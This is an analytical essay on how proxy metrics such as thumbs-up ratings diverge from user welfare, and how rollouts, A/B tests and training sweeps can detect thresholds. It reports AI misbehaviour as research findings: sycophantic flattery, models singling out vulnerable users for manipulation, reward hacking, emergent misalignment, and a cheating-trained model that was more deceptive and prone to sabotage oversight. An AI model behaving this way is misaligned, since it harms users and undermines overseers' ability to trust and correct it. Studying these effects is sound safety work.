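# Staged rollouts, A/B tests and regulatory sandboxes as ways to find hidden thresholds in proxy divergence

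## Proxies, targets and the two shapes of divergence

Developers usually train an AI system to score well on something they can measure, because what they want is too expensive or too vague to measure at scale. The measurable quantity is the *proxy*, and what it is meant to stand for is the *target*. A chatbot company can count thumbs-up ratings by the million, but it has no count of the people its chatbot served well. As long as higher ratings go with better service, training on the ratings improves the service. But ratings can also rise while the service gets worse. *Divergence* is the loss on the target that comes with pushing the proxy further.

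Companies and regulators look for divergence by trying a change on a limited scale. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns people to the old or the new version and compares their outcomes. In a staged rollout, it gives the change to growing shares of users, with a check at each stage. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises the trial of a product for a limited time and under agreed conditions. Each method uses a small trial to predict what would happen at a larger scale, which works well if divergence grows smoothly but can fail badly if it stays small for a while and then jumps.

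### A chatbot and its thumbs-up ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The company trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew it had a problem, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

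The proxy in this example is the rating and the target is that users are well served. Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter and agree with its user, pulls them apart. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both sides at once in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one of them, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those with the sycophantic model came away about 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right and about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair things. Across the experiments people also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were keener to use the model again. A count of thumbs-up ratings would have picked the wrong model. (The experiments recorded what people said they were willing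 to do, which is some way short of what they later did.)

Let T(x) be how well the chatbot serves its users, on average, when the company has pushed the proxy by an amount x. The divergence is D(x) = T(0) − T(x). It is zero before anyone applies the change, positive where the change has made users worse off, and negative where it has helped them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a different quantity, the "proxy gap", as the true reward minus the proxy reward for the same output. That gap can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that adds the same constant to every answer's true reward. Every answer then has a gap, but the proxy ranks the answers exactly as the true reward does, so choosing by it hurts nobody.

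T is an average, so it can hide large losses among a few users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated user feedback and found that even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. If each of those users loses 0.5 on the target, the average divergence is 0.01, which most tests would miss.

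D(0) = 0 also does not measure how good the starting model was. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models through their training and found that sycophancy was mostly in place before the stage that uses human preferences. That stage raised it in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models learned from fixed sets of paired answers rather than from live ratings, so the result does not rule out the thumbs-up signal as a cause of sycophancy in GPT-4o. But showing that ratings made a chatbot sycophantic requires comparing doses, not just finding that the chatbot is sycophantic.

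The general principle is Goodhart's law, which holds that a number stops being a reliable guide to quality once people aim at it. Wang and colleagues explain the usual mechanism. Early in training, a high proxy score goes with real quality, but strong optimization pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator's scores mean little. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of the law, one of which, the extremal, concerns relationships that break down at extreme values. Goodhart's law predicts that proxy and target will diverge, but it doesn't specify the shape of the curve.

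### Three kinds of dose

The *dose* is how much of a change somebody applies. For the chatbot, it can be the weight of the thumbs-up signal, the amount of optimization, or the share of people who get the new model. Any of these scales may have a *threshold*, a dose beyond which divergence jumps or starts to grow much faster.

OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Such a shift in weight could produce a threshold. Suppose training scores each reply as (1 − w) × accuracy + w × approval. On some question an honest correction gets 1.0 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering reply gets 0.5 and 0.9. The correction scores higher when w is below 0.5 and the flattery scores higher when w is above it, so the switch on that question is sudden. Other questions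 will have different break-even points, so the share of questions on which flattery scores higher may rise quite smoothly as w increases. That share jumps only if many questions switch at about the same weight.

The amount of optimization is how hard training, or selection among candidate answers, pushes towards high scores with the reward held fixed. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, represent it by a number β. The optimized model gives each reply its original probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0 nothing changes, and as β grows, probability shifts to the highest-scoring replies. On questions that contained a user's mistaken belief, the reward models they tested gave agreeing replies the higher average score in roughly 30 to 40 percent of cases. More optimization made the model more sycophantic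 on those questions and less so on the others. Yang and colleagues may have found such small average changes partly because opposite effects like these nearly cancelled.

The share of people reached also matters, because some effects hardly exist until a large share of people use the same system. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If 1 percent of people take their quarrels to the chatbot, independently of one another, both sides will consult it in about one in ten thousand quarrels, but if everyone does, both sides will consult it in every quarrel.

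A test that is small in one respect is often full-scale in another. The GPT-4o A/B test reached few people, but they used the finished model, fully optimized and with the full weight on thumbs-up ratings. The sycophancy was already present, but OpenAI concedes that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect it, and it had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. OpenAI mainly failed to measure the target, and a larger test with the same measurements might well have produced the same favorable result.

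### Smooth growth, turning points, jumps and hysteresis

Divergence grows smoothly when each small increase in dose adds a small loss, so nearby readings predict the next one fairly well. It has a turning point when the target improves up to some dose and gets worse beyond it. It jumps when crossing a threshold adds a large loss at once. A jump has *hysteresis* when lowering the dose again does not restore the earlier state.

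Wahi gives a small example with a turning point that can be calculated exactly. A model can produce five possible outputs, and a flawed scorer gives its two highest scores to two outputs that are rare and poor. The dose is the number of outputs the model draws before the scorer selects the one with the highest score. With one draw, the expected true reward is 0.31. With eight draws, Wahi's formula gives 0.68, and with a hundred it gives 0.29, slightly worse than no selection. Over the same three doses, the proxy score rises from 0.30 to 0.78 to 0.95. Someone who stopped testing at eight draws would have seen both numbers rise and had good reason to increase the dose further.

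A test under weak optimization can even show the wrong direction for an effect. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where agreeing replies all score 1 and correcting replies mostly score 0, but a rare few score very high. If 1 percent of the correcting replies score 3, sycophancy is above its starting level when the optimization strength β is below about 2.25, and below it when β is larger. If the two groups' scores are swapped, a cautious test finds a less sycophantic model, but the full-strength version is more sycophantic than the starting model.

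An imperfect proxy can produce any of these shapes. Wahi notes that earlier work on selection among outputs found steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery, all under different conditions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) traces much of the difference to how often extreme values occur. Selecting harder keeps helping when extreme quality is more common than extreme error in the proxy, but becomes useless or harmful when extreme error is more common. Extreme errors are by definition rare in ordinary data, so a developer has few examples from which to estimate them. Curves measured in experiments that vary AI training step by step are a better guide here than theory.

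The theory is thinner for true thresholds. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that an AI agent puts all its resources into the task until it reaches a critical level of capability. Beyond that level, the agent gains more from degrading its own evaluation than from further work on the task, so it starts to divert resources to degrading the evaluation. The argument makes such a level plausible, but a complete proof needs a further condition that the paper does not verify. Even if the conjecture holds, the diversion may begin gradually, in which case the curve bends at the critical level without jumping.

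The chatbot's effects could plausibly show hysteresis. OpenAI could restore the old model in about a day, but that would not repair a friendship that someone had ended with the new model's encouragement. It is unknown whether such losses were common in April 2025.

### Two curves that agree until it matters

Let the dose x run from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full change). On curve A, the divergence is 0.1x. Curve B matches curve A up to x = 0.4 and is 0.8 higher at every dose above that.

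| Dose x | Divergence on curve A | Divergence on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A company that tests at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 gets three readings that lie exactly on a straight line. Extending the line to full dose gives 0.10. If curve B is correct, the actual figure is 0.90, nine times as much.

More data at the same doses would not help distinguish the two curves. Someone who starts out giving curve B a probability of 10 percent should still give it 10 percent after a million users at doses up to 0.4, because both curves predict those readings equally well. The larger sample makes the estimate at 0.4 more precise but does not reduce the uncertainty at 1. The readings do rule out a jump at a dose already tried, say 0.3, provided its effects show up promptly. Learning about a jump at 0.41 requires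 either testing that dose or knowing something about the mechanism that produces the jump.

### Adjusting as one learns, or setting limits first

There are broadly two ways to manage a change whose effects are uncertain. An adaptive policy increases the change, measures the effects and adjusts. A precautionary policy sets a limit beforehand and keeps to it without waiting for evidence of harm. The case for each depends heavily on how the gap between proxy and target grows as the change gets larger.

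Suppose a company goes straight to full dose, takes a month to notice trouble, and then retreats to 0.4. On curve A the loss is only 0.1, so there is little to notice. On curve B without hysteresis, users suffer a divergence of 0.9 for one month and 0.04 afterwards. That averages 0.054 a month over five years, compared with 0.04 if the company had never gone past 0.4, so the mistake does fairly little harm. With hysteresis, the extra 0.8 stays after the retreat. The five-year average is then 0.84, and noticing the problem in a week instead of a month would barely change it.

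So smooth divergence favours adjusting as one learns, and so does a jump that people can spot and undo quickly. Meta took this adaptive approach with its social chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes week-long A/B tests that typically gave each arm 10 percent of traffic. The twelfth model version was over-optimized against the reward model, the learned scorer that stood in for user engagement. It beat its predecessor in 70.7 percent of the scorer's comparisons on user traffic, above the usual range of 50 to 65 percent, while the depth of real users' engagement fell by 2.9 percent. The team then capped this win rate at 65 percent for later versions, and engagement gains returned. Engagement is itself only a proxy for how well users are served, so the recovery doesn't establish that they were served better.

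When crossing a threshold does irreversible damage, there is a case for setting limits beforehand, because the evidence that would justify them appears only as the damage occurs. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers some theoretical support. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want, but a sufficiently constrained agent can still improve on the status quo. A limit can therefore preserve some of the benefit. However, the theorem proves only that a safe level of constraint exists, and a regulator cannot use it to work out what that level is.

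Limits can also block benefits. If curve A is the true one, a permanent cap at 0.4 spares users a divergence of 0.06 but gives up whatever else the remaining 60 percent of the dose would have brought, such as a cheaper or more useful product. Capping every change whose curve might conceivably jump would stop nearly everything. The case for precaution is strong when there is a specific reason to expect hysteresis, such as that people will reorganize their work or relationships around the system, but weak when the only argument is that nobody has tested the full dose yet.

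## What the divergence curve looks like when AI training is varied step by step

Researchers in a laboratory can test doses up to full strength, because nobody relies on the models they damage. They can also train a fresh copy at every dose, which gives them the whole curve instead of only its first few points. Some of these experiments have found smooth curves with a turning point. Others have found apparent jumps, though researchers disagree about whether the jumps are real.

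### A smooth rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the divergence curve that much later work builds on. They needed true quality scores for a very large number of answers, and paying people to judge them would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained proxy reward models, most of them much smaller, on its choices. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

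Their dose, d, is the square root of the KL distance between the optimized model and the starting model. The KL distance is the average, over the optimized model's replies, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each reply is under the optimized model than under the starting model. It is 0 when the two models are identical.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the model drafts n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. The gold reward R, measured from the starting model's level, followed a different formula in each case:

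- Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the data separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. (This β is unrelated to the one Shapira and colleagues use for optimization strength.) The divergence is −R.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives a gain of 0.9 at d = 1 and 1.6 at d = 2. The slope of the curve is 1 − 0.2d, so the gain peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It falls back to zero at d = 10, and beyond that the optimized model is worse than the starting model. These constants were chosen only to give round numbers. Reaching d = 5, a KL distance of 25, would take about 200 billion drafts per question, and the measured curves turned down much sooner.

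Cautious testing can locate the peak of a curve like this from readings taken well before it. Dividing each gain by its dose gives 0.9 at d = 1 and 0.8 at d = 2. These values fall on the line α − βd, so the two readings are enough to recover both constants and predict the peak at d = 5. But a small change in the second reading shifts the prediction considerably. If that reading is 1.65 instead of 1.60, the predicted peak moves to 6.5, and if it is 1.55, the peak moves to 4.1.

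Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula in this way. They settled on it using up to 1,000 drafts, then checked it on up to 60,000, and it passed. The check increased the dose, d, by only about a third, from 2.4 to 3.2, because d is the square root of the KL distance, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that value of d. For best-of-n, it falls to zero at twice the value of d at its peak. Gao and colleagues doubt that the reinforcement learning formula holds near d = 0, where its slope is infinite and where a cautious tester would begin. They also warn against comparing d across methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n to achieve a similar effect.

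*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao's logarithmic formula to such training, with GPT-4's judgments as the target, and found that it worked well. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, but the choice between them matters a great deal outside the range of the data. If both curves peak at d = 2 with a gain of 1, they are never more than 0.15 apart between d = 1 and d = 3, but at d = 6 the logarithmic curve gives a loss of 0.3 and the quadratic a loss of 3.

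Random error in the proxy alone would not make the curve turn down. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the average share of any proxy gain that is real is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality on average, however far the optimization goes. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed therefore means that the proxies had another kind of error, such as badly overrating some answers.

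The curve may be less smooth with people as judges, since the gold model was a neural network of the same family as the proxies. Even in this setup, there was something like a threshold in the amount of training data. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and beyond that point more data improved all of them.

### How many times the curve can turn

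In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) asked which shapes the curve can take when a program selects among a model's answers. They tracked the average true reward while increasing a setting, such as n, that raises both the average proxy score and the KL distance. The *hacking threshold* is the setting beyond which true reward falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Although "threshold" suggests an abrupt change, this is a turning point, and the curve may turn down quite gently there.

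The four shapes that Wahi lists, from steady improvement to decline followed by recovery ("reward grokking"), come from this analysis. Each has at most one turning point, and Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem that there can never be more. It has three conditions:

- Raising the setting shifts the odds between any two answers towards the one with the higher proxy score.
- The rate at which an answer's log-probability changes with the setting varies continuously with its proxy score and is always greater for higher scores.
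- True reward is never negative and has an upper limit.

Best-of-n selection satisfies the first two.

However, the theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose that, when a model's answers are ranked by proxy score, the bottom half are worthless, the next 30 percent are good, the next 19 percent are worthless flattery, and the top 1 percent are excellent. If good and excellent answers count as 1 and the rest as 0, the chance that best-of-n returns a 1 is 0.8ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 31 percent for one answer, 42 percent for three, 18 percent for fifteen and 63 percent for a hundred. The curve turns twice, even though the example meets all three conditions.

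The theorem requires a further condition, which best-of-n meets if average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. To rely on this, a tester would need to know the quality of the highest-scoring answers, which are the rarest. Khalaf and colleagues also provide an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the best setting, but it requires both true and proxy scores for a sample of answers, so a company with no measure of its target cannot use it.

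Reassuringly, best-of-n selection can return only answers that the starting model produced, as Wahi observes. Suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the proxy and gets the top score. With 100 drafts, the program returns such an answer 1 percent of the time, with 1,000 drafts 9.5 percent, and with 10,000 drafts 63 percent. Drawing ten times as many drafts can at most multiply the rate by ten. Training has no such limit, because it can turn a rare answer into the model's usual one.

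### Misalignment that seems to appear suddenly

The best-known candidates for a jump come from *emergent misalignment*. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned (trained further) on insecure computer code could become malicious in conversations unrelated to code. This kind of training rewards a model for imitating its examples, so flawed examples make a flawed proxy, and the share of bad examples can serve as the dose.

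In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share that were incorrect. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who surveyed reward hacking.) They then tested the resulting models on 44 questions unrelated to the training. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the examples were incorrect for health advice, and 75 percent for code. At lower shares, measured misalignment was 0 percent.

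The danger point for one subject may not hold for another. Applying the danger point for code to health advice would have set the limit three times too high.

Wang and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many separate features, many of which people can interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on text by morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in misaligned models removed much of the misalignment. In the mixture experiments, this feature had already risen substantially at 5 percent bad data, for both code and health, while the behaviour tests still showed 0 percent misalignment.

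A tester facing curves A and B would want just this kind of quantity, because it moves at low doses and depends on the mechanism behind the later trouble. It also rose in a model that the team had trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0 percent on the main misalignment test, but in other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

But the team picked out the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, an advantage that a company testing a new product would lack. When they ranked features using only the training examples, without the misalignment questions, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100 of 2.1 million. A person reading through those 100 might have become suspicious, but the team did not test whether anyone could have identified which features cause harm without knowing what harm to look for.

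The dose can also be the number of training steps. Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice by training small adapters, which are weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. At one point in training, the adapter's weights abruptly changed direction. The gradient norm, a measure of how strongly the training data push the weights to change, peaked, and around the same time the model's answers quickly got worse. Arnold and Lörch (2025) measured the change in answers with statistical distances and found that behaviour shifted after the peak. A developer watching the gradient would have had some warning but would have misjudged when the behaviour changed.

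### How a pass/fail score can make a slope look like a jump

All of these behaviour tests turn a graded judgment into a yes or a no. In a typical test, a second AI model scores each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and an answer below 30 counts as misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) cite a general objection to this practice from Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who showed that apparently sudden gains in AI abilities can become gradual when researchers use a continuous score.

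Suppose a model's average alignment score starts at 90 and drops 10 points with each additional tenth of the dose, and scores for individual answers are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 10.

| Dose | Average score | Answers scoring below 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0.0% |
| 0.2 | 70 | 0.0% |
| 0.3 | 60 | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 50 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 15.9% |
| 0.6 | 30 | 50.0% |

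The average score falls in a straight line, while the failure rate on the pass/fail measure stays near zero and then rises sharply. Rao and colleagues collected 400 test answers from each version of their model. With that many answers, a tester at dose 0.3 would more likely than not see no failures, even though the average score would already have dropped by 30 points.

Nadaf (2026) found a similar pattern in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that separate reckless speakers from careful ones, then added activity along those directions to a model that had received no bad training. As the added amount increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0 percent to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent. The increases grew larger at each step, but the share never jumped suddenly from none to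 all. Adding a random direction of the same size had no effect.

Nadaf also found that the AI judge used only about ten different scores, so a rate based on a cut-off of 30 mostly reflects how often the judge gave one particular score. As an alternative, Nadaf measured the probability the model assigns to a fixed set of misaligned answers compared with aligned ones. This measure is continuous and changes early.

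The log-probability of misaligned answers can also rise after harmless training. Nadaf trained one copy of the model on bad examples from four subjects and another on an equal amount of harmless data, also from four subjects. The bad examples raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 128 units and the harmless ones raised it by 115. Yet the judge found misalignment in 26.9 percent of the first model's answers and only 1.0 percent of the second's. Anyone who used the raw probability as an alarm would have stopped a harmless change. A sensitive early signal needs to be compared with the effect of an equal amount of harmless training, just as an A/B test needs a control group.

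The objection about scoring has limits. In the table, the average score follows a straight line, but users may be harmed only when an answer is bad enough that acting on it would be disastrous. If so, the pass/fail column is closer to the target, and its steep rise is real. The average score makes failures easier to predict. A tester with average scores at 0, 0.2 and 0.3 could extend the line and see that half the answers will fail by 0.6, while a tester with only the failure rates would have almost nothing to extrapolate from.

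### The dispute over whether the jumps are real

Rao and colleagues then tested emergent misalignment by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, in repeated cycles on risky and safe financial advice. The model became misaligned, as earlier work had reported, but the internal signs of an abrupt transition were mostly absent.

To look for abrupt transitions, they followed Turner's method of comparing the adapter's direction of movement just before and just after each training step. An abrupt transition should show up as a sharp turn. They saw one at about step 200 in the first phase of risky training, but it did not line up with the rise in misaligned answers and did not reappear in later phases. The path swung back and forth throughout training, whether the model was getting better or worse. They did not deny that the phenomenon exists, but concluded that the existing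 evidence overstates how robust it is.

Nadaf, who studied the same model, replied that this evidence is thin. Rao and colleagues did not repeat their runs with different random seeds, and they did not work out how large a spike chance alone would produce. Nor did they intervene on the model's internal activity. When Nadaf did so, by removing the reckless-speaker directions throughout training on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to 0.0, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 percent. That is strong evidence that the misalignment has a definite internal cause. (The treated model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained on, so Nadaf may have removed the capacity to play a bad character at all.)

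The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Nadaf's result supports a real mechanism, but the smoothly accelerating injection rates don't show that it switches on at a threshold. Rao's result weakens the case for a sharp transition in the weights, which is different from a sharp change in behaviour. On present evidence, emergent misalignment is real and rises steeply with dose in some models, but a discontinuity remains unproven.

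The effect also doesn't appear in every model. Nadaf cites Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who tried to reproduce it in twelve open models and found it consistently in only two, with the effect concentrated at the largest sizes. So a developer who tries a risky dataset on a small model first, because it's cheaper, may see no problem and learn little about how the large model will behave.

### Whether lowering the dose undoes the damage

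Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse, at least on their main test. They took the model they had made misaligned with 6,000 insecure code examples and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each (140 in total, though the paper counts 120), misalignment was down to 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on good health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent. Roughly one good example for every forty or fifty bad ones was enough, which looks like the opposite of hysteresis.

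Recovery was less complete on a wider set of tests. Some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour without removing what the model had originally learned.

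When Rao and colleagues trained their spoiled model on safe advice, it recovered within 40 examples and then resisted a second round of risky training. They then noticed that their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, a difference they had not intended. After they matched the lengths, a second round of risky training spoiled the model again.

Their abstract says that rapid realignment largely disappeared. Nadaf argues instead that the model still recovered when given safe training but the immunity disappeared, and the body of the paper supports this. Nadaf adds that Rao and colleagues generated the long answers themselves, so the flaw does not apply to earlier work such as Wang's. On this reading, the model can move back and forth between the two states, with no sign of hysteresis in either direction. The first version of the experiment had seemed to show a lasting change because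 of the length of the answers.

A repaired model can also pass its tests while the problem remains. Nadaf edited a spoiled model's weights to remove the reckless-speaker directions, then injected activity along them. Misbehaviour returned at the same injected dose as in the unedited model. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), whom Nadaf cites, found that several standard remedies reduced misalignment, but that some of it reappeared with particular prompts. To show that lowering a dose has restored the earlier state, a tester would have to check how easily the misbehaviour returns, as well as whether it has stopped.

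*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports the most direct test for hysteresis. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Pollanen trained three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 settings of DPO's main strength parameter, from 0.0005 to 0.1, and tested each on small sets of questions on topics such as logic, arithmetic and formatting.

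The three models responded differently. Qwen's scores changed smoothly. DPO training pushes up the preference score, but in LLaMA the logic score got worse as the preference score got better, with a correlation of −0.91 across the settings, so proxy and target clearly diverged. In Mistral, the logic score was negative at most settings and rose above zero only in a narrow band around 0.01.

The evidence for what Pollanen calls a sharp transition in Mistral is weak. The logic score rests on three questions, and the main sweep used one run per setting. Around the band, the scores at 0.008, 0.009, 0.010 and 0.012 were +0.16, −0.06, +0.04 and +0.15. At 0.006, where Pollanen repeated the training with five random seeds, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.13, so the differences inside the band could easily be noise.

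For the hysteresis test, Pollanen trained Mistral along two paths that ended at the same setting. One spent 200 steps at 0.01, and the other spent 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the logic score averaged +0.29 on the direct path and −0.12 on the path through 0.02, where formatting was also worse. Pass/fail scoring cannot explain the difference, because Pollanen scored both paths the same way and they ended at the same setting. The standard test gives p = 0.032 for logic. A more cautious rank-based test gives p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs.

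Two problems make the result hard to interpret. The detour had twice as much training, so the extra 200 steps may have caused the damage regardless of the setting. A third path, with 400 steps at 0.01, would have separated the explanations. It's also unclear which setting applies more pressure. In the standard derivation of DPO, the parameter is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so raising it should keep the model closer to that starting point. Pollanen treats a higher value as stronger pressure, yet suggests elsewhere that above the sensitive band the penalty may dominate and constrain the training. If the standard reading is right, the detour began with the weaker pressure. The experiment would then show that a model's training history matters, but not that the model fails to recover from too much pressure.

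*Capability Traps in DPO* reports lasting damage to a model's mathematics and formatting after a brief period of aggressive training. Its design matches Pollanen's so closely that it is probably a later version of the same study, and it therefore adds little independent support.

AI developers can often avoid hysteresis by restoring a saved copy of the earlier weights, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update of April 2025, instead of trying to train the damage away. Hysteresis becomes a practical problem when the fault entered early and the developer wants to keep months of later work, or when other people have already downloaded the faulty model and built on it.

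## Controlled tests of a changed objective

Training experiments can show that a changed objective makes a model flatter people more, but not whether its users end up better or worse off, because the models in these experiments have no users. Companies try to find out how users are affected by running A/B tests on their live products. These tests can measure even a rare harm quite precisely, but only if the company counts that harm, includes enough people and waits long enough.

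### From random assignment to a decision

Suppose a company wants to add thumbs-up ratings to its chatbot's training objective. It trains two models that differ only in whether the objective includes these ratings. It then randomly assigns each user to the old model (the control group) or the new one (the treatment group), and users keep the same model each time they return. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded.

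Before the test starts, the company picks the outcome that will decide the launch. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, call this the overall evaluation criterion. When the test ends, the company subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's to estimate the effect. The estimate will be somewhat off because of who happened to land in each group, and its standard error gives the typical size of that chance variation. By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens only 5 percent of the time if the change has no effect. (The calculation assumes no interference, meaning that nobody's outcome depends on which version other people got.)

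Kohavi and colleagues recommend continuously running A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. About 5 percent of results should come out significant. If many more do, the testing system has a fault.

### How many people a rare harm requires

The usual rule for the number of people in each group, or arm, is n ≈ 16σ²/δ², where δ is the smallest effect the company wants to detect and σ² is the variance of the outcome between people. *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) gives the formula behind it. The 16 assumes a 5 percent false-alarm rate, which requires 1.96 standard errors, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which requires another 0.84. The sum is 2.80, and its square is 7.85. Doubling that, because both groups' averages are noisy, gives 15.7, or about 16.

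Suppose a harm affects 0.10 percent of users and the new objective raises this to 0.12 percent. For a yes/no outcome with rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), or 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999. The effect δ is 0.0002, so n = 16 × 0.000999 / 0.0002², or about 400,000 people per arm. Using the average of the two rates, as Zhou and colleagues do for yes/no outcomes, raises this to about 440,000. With 400,000 people per arm, the company should expect 400 harmed users under the old objective and 480 under the new one, and the difference would vary by about 30 by chance. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, to 1.6 million per arm.

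Harm rates of this order are realistic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They found that 0.076 percent had severe "reality distortion potential", which includes cases where the chatbot confirms a user's delusion. This figure measures the potential for harm, and the number of people harmed could be higher or lower.

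Ratings are much easier to test. If half of all ratings are thumbs-up and the company wants to detect a rise to 52 percent, it needs only 10,000 people per arm, with one rating each. With arms of that size, the same harm would affect about 10 people in one and 12 in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A test sized for the proxy can therefore measure the change in ratings clearly while providing almost no information about the harm.

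For the same reason, "no significant increase in harm" is a poor rule for approving a launch, because small tests pass it easily. A better rule sets the largest acceptable increase beforehand and requires the test to exclude anything larger. If 400 people in each arm of 400,000 suffer the harm, the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase extends to 0.014 percentage points, so the test has excluded an increase of 0.02 points but not one of 0.01.

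Two practical problems increase the required sample size. First, companies usually assign users at random but may count sessions or conversations, and those from the same person resemble each other. In Zhou and colleagues' worked example, the standard formula gives 1,440 sessions when the correct figure is 3,986. Second, a classifier used to detect the harm can make errors. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of users, the flagged share starts at about 0.2 percent instead of 0.1, and the company needs about 800,000 people per arm to detect the same increase.

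### Adding doses to see the shape

An A/B test with two arms measures only one difference, so it can't show whether harm rises steadily or jumps at a threshold. Suppose the rate of harm is 0.10 percent with no weight on ratings and 0.12 percent with full weight. At half weight, it could be 0.11 percent if harm rises in a straight line, 0.10 percent if it jumps at a higher weight, or 0.12 percent if it has already jumped.

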